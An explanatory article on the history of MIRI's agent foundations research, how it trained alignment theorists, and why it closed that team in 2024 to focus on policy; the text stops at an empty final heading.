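# MIRI's 2024 exit from agent foundations research and the training of alignment theorists

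## What is agent foundations research, and what does a newcomer have to learn?

In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would be its top focus. At the end of June it parted with its agent foundations team, which worked on the mathematical side of AI alignment. MIRI had been these researchers' main institutional home for about a decade.

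AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend, especially when the systems are more capable than people. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which set out MIRI's research programme, defines the term slightly more strictly, calling a system aligned if it is smarter than humans and reliably pursues beneficial goals. Reliability matters because a system can pass every test its designers think of and still do something else in the world, since a capable search process finds solutions that nobody had in mind. In the paper's example, a genetic algorithm tasked with building an oscillator instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up the signal of nearby computers.

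Agent foundations is alignment research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, decide, trust and change themselves. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. MIRI adopted the name after the research had begun. According to a July 2016 note on *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it did so to distinguish the programme from another agenda it was about to pursue in parallel.

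Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain the purpose of agent foundations research. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the game as a tree of possible positions that a program can search backwards from the end. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it, it is hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Agent foundations researchers want an equivalent idea for general intelligence. Gillen makes the same case in a 2026 announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, arguing that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, but people who build AI systems cannot.

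### The main problems

Decision theory studies how to find the best action available to an agent, which requires working out what would happen if the agent did something it will not in fact do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy will make the same move, so the two can achieve mutual cooperation. Yet standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection. It is easy to say that the copy's move should vary with the agent's, but much harder to say what should happen when the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the agent only 98% of the time.

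The study of logical uncertainty concerns reasoners who have not had time to work out all the consequences of what they know. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of any hypothesis.

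Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models place the agent outside its environment, where it can act on the environment without thinking about its own parts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the problem this causes for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every environment in a very wide class, roughly those that a computer can approximate from below. AIXI itself falls outside that class, so it does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI, and the paper concludes that the usual guarantees no longer apply in such worlds.

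A system is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or switch it off. The shutdown problem, a toy version of corrigibility, is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

Finally, researchers study tiling agents to learn when an agent can trust a successor, or a modified version of itself, to keep some desired property. The property should repeat from one generation to the next, like a tile across a floor.

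### A worked example: the Löbian obstacle

Tiling is also the clearest example of a theorist's daily work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff wrote the paper that opened the subject in 2013. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes a draft of some 20,000 words for "mathematicians or the highly mathematically literate", but the central difficulty can be explained more briefly.

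Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory *T*, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic plus a description of its surroundings, and takes an action only if *T* proves the action safe. It considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future decisions, because if it could foresee them all, the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to argue in general terms that whatever its successor does will be safe, because the successor acts only when *T* proves an action safe, and whatever *T* proves safe is safe.

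Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". The middle step of the argument requires *T* to prove, for every action *a*,

□(*a* is safe) → (*a* is safe).

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out, although trusting one's own reasoning looks harmless. The theorem states that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. *T* can therefore prove "if *T* proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that it already proves safe. If *T* proved the statement for all actions, it would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. The agent must therefore either refuse to build its successor or work in a theory that proves every action safe.

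The proof is short and starts by assuming that *T* proves □φ → φ. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence ψ that *T* proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Roughly, ψ means "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ".

1. *T* proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). Because *T* can reason about how proofs combine, it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. *T* can check its own proofs, so it proves □ψ → □□ψ. With line 1, this gives □ψ → □φ.
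3. The assumption turns □φ into φ, so *T* proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. So *T* proves ψ, hence also □ψ, and by line 3 it proves φ.

The argument needs only self-referential sentences and a few modest rules about provability, so it doesn't depend on what "safe" means or on much else about *T*. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy satisfy these rules and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences.

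A parent agent can justify handing over to a successor that uses a weaker theory, because the parent's own theory can prove the weaker one sound. But each generation then reasons less powerfully than the one before, the opposite of what a self-improving system needs. Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), describes two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. He also considers the blunter remedy of forbidding the second agent to act and using it only to prove theorems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead changes the logic, offering two systems meant to avoid the obstacle while keeping a defensible account of knowledge and belief.

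Others hoped to avoid the problem by using probabilistic reasoning. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that probabilistic agents tile. Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious because many of the Gödelian obstacles had reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

Abram Demski, a member of the MIRI team until it closed, continued working on the question afterwards. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, March 2025) presents tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10; on tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed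 over the $10 on heads. Once the coin shows heads, the agent can only lose money by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays. Such an agent should have little reason to rewrite itself, because it already acts as its earlier self would have wished. Demski and colleagues knew of no earlier published proof of this.

They give three theorems, and are unhappy with all of them to different degrees. In the version of UDT that chooses an entire policy at once, the result follows almost immediately. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, a policy that involves self-modification does no better than one that behaves identically without it. But a single computation has then decided everything in advance, so there is no later self to trust. They next consider the version of UDT that chooses one action at a time,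 and assume that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. This also yields a theorem, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because the trust follows directly from it.

The last theorem is better because it satisfies the Vingean principle, or nearly does. The agent knows only that its later choices will follow the UDT rule, and not which actions the rule will select. But the theorem has restrictive conditions. Each self-modification may change only one response to one observation, and the agent must be able to estimate the value of its best future action before knowing what the action is. Demski and colleagues compare the second condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present the results as sketches. Trust was still among the current projects that Gillen listed in 2026 for a new team that Demski had joined.

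### Why the skill was hard to acquire alone

A good mathematics student could verify the first of Demski's theorems in a few minutes. A newcomer mostly has to learn the harder skills of seeing that the theorem doesn't answer the question and knowing which assumption to challenge next.

Agent foundations draws on ordinary subjects such as logic, computability, probability and game theory. But no university department taught them together with this aim, and the way MIRI chose its problems made that likely. Soares and Fallenstein limited their agenda to "uncrowded" topics. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, mainly because an active community was already studying it. A student who took up the remaining topics would therefore find few professors to ask.

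Newcomers also had to help define the problems before they could solve them. One of the agenda's technical problems starts with how to formally define the induction problem for an agent that is part of its environment. Another concerns the probabilities that a reasoner should give to logical sentences before it has thought about them, and the agenda acknowledges that it is not yet clear which properties are desirable, or which are possible. A doctoral student in an established field usually inherits tested definitions, but a beginner here had to propose a definition, prove something with it, and then decide whether the proof revealed a fact about agents or only showed that the definition was bad.

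Much of the judgement this takes seems to have passed from person to person in conversation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff substantially refined the tiling paper with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and refined it again at another in April 2013. Twelve years later, Demski and colleagues credited the approach behind their best theorem to work that Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen did during a MIRI internship. Acknowledgements are thin evidence of how people learn, but these suggest that being there in person helped a great deal.

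The written record was patchy as well. *Understanding Trust* cites sixteen works. Five are posts on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion took place, and three more are reports or drafts from MIRI or its predecessor, including the original tiling paper, still listed as an early draft in 2025. The paper also relies on Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification of logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It describes his construction in an appendix, but an outsider could hardly have built on that work before the paper appeared.

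Newcomers could still learn from a distance. Dai worked out UDT in public forum posts, in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on decision theory, so open discussion could evidently replace some teaching. But this route is slow and uncertain, and it suits people who can already tell a promising idea from a dead end.

Someone who wants to become a theorist therefore looks to a training home for instruction, mentors and paid posts. A training home here means an organisation or programme where a newcomer can grow into the work. Instruction covers the established mathematics and the reading list, including forum posts and drafts. It is the easiest of the three to supply and copy, because the same notes and lectures can serve any number of students. A mentor can, for example, read a half-formed definition and explain why someone abandoned a similar one years ago. Mentoring takes hours of an experienced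 researcher's time for each student, and there were never many such researchers.

Paid research jobs matter because the work is slow. The tiling question was twelve years old when Demski and colleagues published their sketches, and few people can pursue such a problem in their spare time. Salaries also keep experienced theorists in the field, where they can mentor newcomers. When an institute closes a research team, those jobs end immediately, though the team's papers remain available. Whether the mentoring continues depends on what the researchers do next and whether it leaves them time for students.

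## How did MIRI train and employ theorists before 2024?

At the start of 2014 MIRI employed one full-time technical researcher. Over the next five years it added local study groups, a reading guide, a summer school, internships and a growing number of salaried positions, which together provided most of what a newcomer to agent foundations needed. Nearly all of the programmes open to outside applicants seem to have ended by about 2020, well before MIRI closed the agent foundations team in 2024.

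### Workshops and local groups

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the tiling paper at the first two workshops in a MIRI series. Four people attended the first, in November 2012, and twelve attended the second at various times over three weeks in April 2013. MIRI planned for eight newcomers, from universities including Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley, to join the original four for the first nine days in April, after which the four would continue alone. A third workshop, on the Löbian obstacle, followed in July. MIRI wanted people with a strong mathematics background and urged them to apply even if they could not come that week, because it told earlier applicants about new workshops long before advertising them. It then announced a week-long workshop in Oxford for November (MIRI, 2013) and another workshop for December.

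The workshops were a good way to find staff. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI credited them with both of that year's new researchers in Friendly AI, its older name for aligned AI. But it had also learned that people who had not spent a long time following the research found it hard to contribute, even if they were good at mathematics.

MIRI planned a series of tutorials in many cities. It reported in its *2014 Review* (2015) that most of its research programme's effort that year had gone into attracting new researchers and making the material easier to learn. This was the main reason MIRI wrote its technical agenda, the Soares and Fallenstein paper released around the turn of the year. It was also why MIRI created a new research guide and a programme called MIRIx.

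Through its MIRIx programme, MIRI paid the expenses of workshops that other people organised. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers around a whiteboard, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting to give tutorials. It said it wanted to find people to invite to its main workshops, and people to hire. About 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop by March 2015. The programme's web page, which MIRI has since marked obsolete, lists 15 groups, including ones in Kagoshima and Zagreb.

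The groups must have varied widely. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, hosted a MIRIx workshop that Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Paul Christiano attended, while a student group might have had no members published in the field. Some local groups did produce research, though. According to MIRI's August 2016 newsletter, Evan Lloyd represented the Los Angeles group at a conference on artificial general intelligence that year and presented work on logical uncertainty.

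MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) announced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where researchers far from Berkeley could also publish and discuss partial results. For a learner, partial results can be more useful than finished papers, because they show which definitions people tried and why they gave them up. In 2018 the developers of LessWrong launched a beta version of the AI Alignment Forum, which covers all kinds of technical safety research, not only agent foundations. It later absorbed the older site, so theorists still had a place to publish, but it no longer belonged to MIRI.

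### The summer programmes

In the summer of 2015, MIRI scheduled six workshops to introduce researchers to its open problems. It also started a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. In 2016, academics and industry researchers could attend a three-week colloquium series that MIRI ran with FHI, and people who wanted to start contributing to the technical agenda could apply for a two-week fellows programme (MIRI, *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program*, 2016).

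The fellows programme soon had far more applicants than places. According to MIRI's *Summer MIRI Updates* (2018), 50 people applied for 20 places in 2017, and over 170 applied for 30 places in 2018. An applicant's chance of a place therefore fell from 40% to under 18%.

CFAR and MIRI's AI Summer Fellows Program was free for fellows. One year's announcement listed crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory, the subjects behind most of the problems in the technical agenda. Fellows also studied CFAR's reasoning techniques and practised research alongside MIRI staff. The 2018 programme had more mathematics than the previous one and ended with participants writing and publishing their own analyses. MIRI judged it more successful than earlier years at starting collaborations that continued afterwards, but did not say how many there were.

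Two weeks or so is long enough to learn the problems and try one with help, but not to acquire the judgement the subject requires. MIRI had internships for that. From June to August 2018, six interns spent ten weeks at the institute. They attended the fellows programme and then pursued their own research, focusing heavily on tiling agents. Among other things, they looked for Vingean reflection in agents that maximise expected utility, the problem on which Demski and colleagues published their theorems in 2025. Alex Mennen, whose internship work Demski's paper credits, was one of the 2018 interns.

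Three more interns came later in 2018, for a total of nine. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported that they stayed about two and a half months on average and that MIRI had spent about $170,000 more on internships. MIRI did this partly to compete for interns with an engineering background, who had other offers. So even in what looks like the best year for trainees, fewer than ten people had more than a few weeks of close contact with MIRI's researchers, and not all of them were theorists.

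The fifth and apparently last fellows programme ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* still described it as the choice for people interested in embedded agency.

### From workshop to staff

Abram Demski's career shows how these programmes could lead to a job. His first recorded workshop was in July 2013, when he was at the University of Southern California, and he joined MIRI's full-time research staff about four years later, in 2017. In 2018 he and Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, published their introduction to embedded agency.

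Sam Eisenstat started in a local group. In February 2015 he organised a MIRIx workshop with four people, including himself, and sent a report on it to the LessWrong group in Waterloo, Ontario (*MIRIxUW workshop report*, 2015). MIRI hired him two years later. By 2018 he had proved a tiling result for logical inductors, which MIRI described as solving one version of the tiling problem for logically uncertain agents.

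Internships could also lead to jobs. Evan Hubinger was a research intern in 2018 and a MIRI researcher by 2020, when he was mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu. He worked mostly on aligning machine learning systems, so his case is better evidence of how MIRI brought people in than of its work on agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy was a contact for the Tel Aviv MIRIx group and became a MIRI research associate, a looser affiliation than a staff job.

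These are the successful cases, and MIRI counted applicants and attendees but did not follow up the hundred or so people who came to MIRIx groups or summer programmes and then did something else. It is also unclear how much the programmes taught those who succeeded, since someone who organises a research workshop for four people in February probably needs little encouragement. The programmes certainly put such people in touch with MIRI and kept them in touch during the years before it could offer them a salary.

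The number of salaried researchers grew quickly at first. MIRI had four full-time technical researchers by March 2015, and it said in *2015 in Review* (2016) that it had doubled its core research team during the year. In the summer of 2016, half of the team turned to a second agenda, on alignment problems in machine learning, while the other half stayed with agent foundations. Progress on the new agenda proved difficult, and the people working on it moved on during 2017. In its July 2017 newsletter, MIRI announced the departure of Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who had attended the April 2013 workshop. MIRI's theory hiring probably peaked with the four full-time researchers it welcomed in the same newsletter: Demski, Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Marcello Herreshoff, co-author of the tiling paper.

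### The turn to engineering

In the same year MIRI started research in new directions, and told donors that it would also continue to work on agent foundations (MIRI, 2017). It disclosed few technical details, but its general aim was to find another basis for optimisation, one as widely applicable as gradient descent and designed from the outset so that people could understand it and direct it at chosen goals. Machine learning systems get their abilities from gradient descent, which adjusts a very large number of parameters a little at a time until performance improves, and their builders do not know how the resulting systems work.

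MIRI also meant to look for parts of cognition that could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than people had so far put into software. All of this involved programming, much of it in Haskell. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) traces the ideas to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun the predecessor of the work about three years earlier. Soares was by then MIRI's executive director. He and Fallenstein had written the 2014 agenda, so the new programme took up the time of two of the people best placed to teach that agenda.

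The new work also changed whom MIRI wanted to hire. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously only known how to speed up its research with an unusual kind of mathematician, whose taste in problems had to match its own very closely. The new work gave clearer signals of progress, such as whether a program passed its type checks, and good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. MIRI set a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019. The three it added in 2018 included Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell developer, and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had written software for self-driving cars.

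Weinstein-Raun came to MIRI through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a new series of workshops that MIRI ran with CFAR. The workshops were free and lasted four and a half days. They were only for people who seemed likely to meet MIRI's technical hiring standard, though they also aimed to interest people in alignment more generally. MIRI ran eight in 2018. One participant joined the staff full-time that year, four took internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. According to MIRI, by the end of 2019 its hires and job trials typically came from these workshops. It ran another eight that year and planned ten for 2020.

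The summer fellows programme was still the better route for mathematicians, as Soares told them, but it ran once a year, while the computer scientists had a workshop about every two months. Interest in learning agent foundations, measured by applications, peaked in 2018, a year after MIRI's main intake of theorists and just as its hiring effort moved to engineers. Many of the 170 applicants may have wanted a general introduction to alignment rather than a career in theory. Those who did want a career in theory were preparing for jobs that MIRI was no longer trying hardest to fill.

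MIRI's spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018, and MIRI (2019) told donors that it had doubled its alignment research team in two years. These figures cover both engineers and theorists, so they do not show that agent foundations grew. MIRI also used a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to support skilled people for three to six months while they retrained. It made two of these retraining grants in 2018, one to Carroll Wainwright, who later worked at Partnership on AI.

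### Keeping research private

MIRI had been publishing a smaller share of its results since early 2017. In November 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

One of Soares's reasons was that nobody could tell in advance whether an insight into alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which show how large the error can be. This makes calculations more reliable but no faster. He thought MIRI should share discoveries like this as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, though nobody could have foreseen this from the theory itself. If MIRI's discoveries were like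 probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and it could take years to find out.

Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who knew they would have to publish tended to avoid ideas that might prove dangerous, and reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from people inside the institute, some of whom had helped shape the policy. Finally, Soares thought that outsiders were getting little from MIRI's early, confused drafts, so withholding them would do little harm.

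He acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks, listing this one first: "We will have a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers". With less published work, there would be fewer chances to test whether a collaboration suited both sides. MIRI would also get less help from visitors and remote scholars. He hoped workshops and internships would make up for the loss of recruits, but expected most of the other drawbacks to have their full effect.

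MIRI's secrecy also made the subject harder to learn, because it hid many current examples of how experienced theorists work. It made location more important, because anyone who wanted to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting had to be in Berkeley.

For example, MIRI's promised paper on a solution to the original tiling problem seems never to have appeared. Soares said in 2018 that he had come across the solution while working on something else, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming in May 2019. A student who took up the problem in 2020 would have known that a solution might exist, but not what it was.

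MIRI's own ratings roughly show the effect on published work. Each year it scored its public progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). For embedded world-models, the area that includes logical induction, MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) gives scores of 5 for 2015, 5 for 2016 and 2 for 2017. The score for 2018 was 1, although Garrabrant had predicted 3. In robust delegation, which includes tiling, the score fell from 4 in 2017 to 1 in 2018. MIRI kept more of its 2018 research private than Garrabrant had expected, and it warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. Some decline was also likely after logical induction, an unusually strong result. The scores don't show how much each cause contributed, but either way outsiders had less new theory to learn from.

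MIRI produced some of its best teaching material in 2018, just as it was making its current research harder to see. Garrabrant published a set of fixed point exercises that year to teach the basic ideas and tools of agent foundations, and MIRI recommended them to beginners along with the research guide. *Embedded Agency* also appeared that year.

Soares wrote in the same update that MIRI was not aiming at field-building, meaning efforts to enlarge the community of researchers. This is somewhat at odds with MIRI having eight workshops, 30 summer fellows and a retraining fund in a single year, and in its review of that year MIRI listed increasing the amount of alignment research in the world among its goals. Most likely, training had become a way for MIRI to recruit, in which case it would last only as long as MIRI was recruiting.

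### The failure of the 2017 programme

MIRI stopped expanding in 2020. In March, because of the pandemic, it moved much of its staff out of Berkeley to more rural areas and relied more on remote work. Most of the ten workshops planned for that year almost certainly did not take place as intended. In December, Soares announced in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

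He did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He made the decision partly because he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and the project was moving too slowly to meet it. Some of the project's staff left MIRI, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and the rest turned to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirmed that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for other approaches.

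The announcement concerned only the engineering-heavy programme. Agent foundations research had continued beside it, and MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as dependent on how one divides up a situation, rather than as fixed. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases where all of the reasoner's hypotheses may be false, as can happen with AIXI. Appel had been a MIRI summer intern in 2018.

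The failure still mattered for people who wanted to become theorists, because the engineering programme had driven MIRI's growth. With no plan to expand, the institute had less reason to run workshops or train recruits. A lack of funds cannot explain why the training programmes did not return. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million and other donors gave about $2 million, and MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser that winter. It later put its yearly expenses for 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020). Even the lowest figure was more than it had spent in 2018, when its training programmes were at their largest.

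One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" in its time. The same employee thought the large research push that failed had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. People can reasonably disagree about how much the theory achieved, but this opinion fits the public record, in which nearly everything an outsider can still read and learn from came from the theorists.

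### What remained at the end of 2023

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. During the next two years it supported agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan. The agent foundations team, which still included Garrabrant and Demski, worked remotely, and changes in its membership occasionally interrupted the work. By then, neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had a technical project that he wanted to make his main work.

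A newcomer's options at the end of 2023 were very different from those in 2018. The exercises, papers and forum posts were still online, but there was no summer programme, no workshop series and, as far as the record shows, no regular internship. A persistent student might still get advice from one of the theorists by writing something good enough to attract their attention. MIRI indirectly funded this advice by paying the theorists' salaries, but students could not apply for it.

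The 2024 decision ended the remaining salaries and put at risk any mentoring the researchers did alongside their own work. It could not have ended the fellows programme or the workshops, which had already stopped about four years earlier. At most, it removed the chance that MIRI would restart them with the same people. The end dates below are approximate where MIRI made no announcement.

| Function | What MIRI offered | At its height | When it stopped |
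|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: live teaching | MIRIx groups, summer fellows programme | 2018, with over 170 applicants for 30 fellows' places | Last known fellows programme in August 2019; MIRIx at an unknown date |
| Instruction: written material | Technical agenda, research guide, exercises, forum | 2015 to 2018 | Older material stayed online; the forum passed into the Alignment Forum after 2018 |
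| Mentors: organised | Research workshops, internships | 2018 for internships, with nine interns | Apparently by 2020 |
| Mentors: informal | Advice from staff theorists | Probably 2017 to 2019 | Continued on a small scale until the team closed in 2024 |
| Paid posts | Full-time research jobs in agent foundations | Probably 2017, when four researchers joined | June 2024, after a contraction from late 2020 |

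## Why did MIRI turn to policy and close the agent foundations team?

MIRI changed direction over about a year and a half. During 2023 its leaders began to put public communication ahead of technical research. They published their new priorities in January 2024 and announced in June 2024 that the agent foundations team would leave. They gave much the same reason each time, which was that they did not expect alignment research to succeed before someone built AI smarter than people. They defended the turn to policy at length but explained the team's closure in a few sentences.

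### The change of direction in 2023

MIRI had long been wary of publicity. In an online discussion in October 2023, a staff member recalled that the prevailing view at MIRI had been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite other people and make them go faster. By then Yudkowsky had already taken his case to the public, with an interview on the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023 and an article in *TIME* in March that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reports that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

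MIRI's leadership changed in the same months. Malo Bourgon, who had run its daily business as chief operating officer, took over as head on a trial basis in February and formally in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. Soares wrote that the change mostly reflected how they already divided the work, but he also gave a more personal reason. Morale had been low in recent years, and he had not seen many hopeful paths. He thought that wider awareness of AI had since opened up social and political possibilities, and that Bourgon was better placed to use them.

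MIRI announced this in October 2023, saying that technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future", though it would continue to support several research programmes. It had also hired Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist who had worked in machine learning laboratories and startups, to lead research, and Gretta Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google, to lead communications.

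According to the same announcement, Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon disagreed about which technical directions were most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget for research he believed in, on top of what MIRI funded as an organisation. A research team at MIRI therefore had good reason to want the support of one of the three.

### The case for an international halt

Bourgon set out the new strategy on 4 January 2024. MIRI would pursue policy, communications and research, and the first two would probably rank above the third. The policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. Communications would mainly serve that aim. In outline, the argument ran as follows:

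1. AI smarter than people may be only a few years away, and if developers rush ahead with their present understanding, the result will very likely be human extinction.
2. Alignment researchers are very unlikely to learn how to prevent this in time.
3. The best hope is therefore that governments agree to stop the development of such systems.
4. In 2023 the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected, so an agreement looked less hopeless than before.
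5. MIRI should therefore put its effort first into making an agreement more likely.

For the first step, Bourgon cited MIRI's autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, which asked when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The median answer was nine years and the mean 14.6. Most answered under ten years, but one answer of 52 pulled the mean up. The poll is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because it covered a small group of people who had chosen to work at MIRI, but it is better evidence of how much time the institute thought it had. The median researcher expected AGI in about as many years as had passed since MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013.

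On the second step, Bourgon wrote that there had not been much progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most of the field was either working on something other than the main difficulty or assuming it away. The failure of the 2017 programme had already left Soares and Yudkowsky without a technical plan they believed in. They were pessimistic before ChatGPT, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky had written that the situation looked incredibly grim and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some at MIRI more pessimistic, because it now seemed that developers might need few or no new ideas to build something catastrophic.

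MIRI's staff did not all share this pessimism equally. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the update, an apparent MIRI staff member wrote that some colleagues were much more optimistic about alignment than Soares. The commenter was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, but would have been much less keen on government intervention without that assumption. The argument for turning to policy therefore depends mostly on step two. If theorists had a fair chance of success within about nine years, an institute with MIRI's history would have had a good case for paying them to try.

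The third step reversed MIRI's view, held until recently, that a technical solution offered more hope than an international agreement. The obstacles to negotiating and enforcing an agreement had seemed obvious, and Bourgon didn't claim that they had gone away. He wanted governments that were not ready for a moratorium to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

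People had become more receptive to warnings about AI, which no longer sounded like science fiction now that anyone could try GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, had spoken publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's communications staff believed that they had misjudged the public because they were used to people in the technology industry dismissing their arguments.

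This is good evidence that people were paying attention, but it does not show that any government was prepared to stop AI development. Bourgon thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but still more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of.

Bourgon also told readers who associated MIRI with mathematics that the institute had changed course several times before. Its founders created it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk. Agent foundations was its primary focus for only about four years, from 2013 until the engineering programme began in 2017. Bourgon did not want MIRI to be tied to old beliefs or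 strategies that had proved mistaken.

### Would a halt make theory useful again?

The argument has a gap concerning theorists. If governments did stop AI development for decades, alignment researchers would have the time they currently lack, and someone would need to have kept the research going. MIRI's stated pessimism about technical research was compatible with this, because it applied to the case in which policy failed to give the field more time.

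A footnote gives Soares's and Yudkowsky's response, which is that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance through whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and then leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. On this view, even a successful halt would not make the agent foundations team's work a priority again, at least not with its present members. That removes what would otherwise be the best reason for a pro-halt organisation to keep a few theorists. However, the June 2024 announcement mentions only the shortage of time, so it is unclear how much this belief influenced the decision.

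The five steps support giving new money and the leaders' attention to policy, but they still don't require MIRI to close anything. In January, Bourgon drew no stronger conclusion. He wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding its research team. The agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, when MIRI made no effort to enlarge it. A reader of the update could reasonably have expected this to continue.

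### A dissent from the head of research

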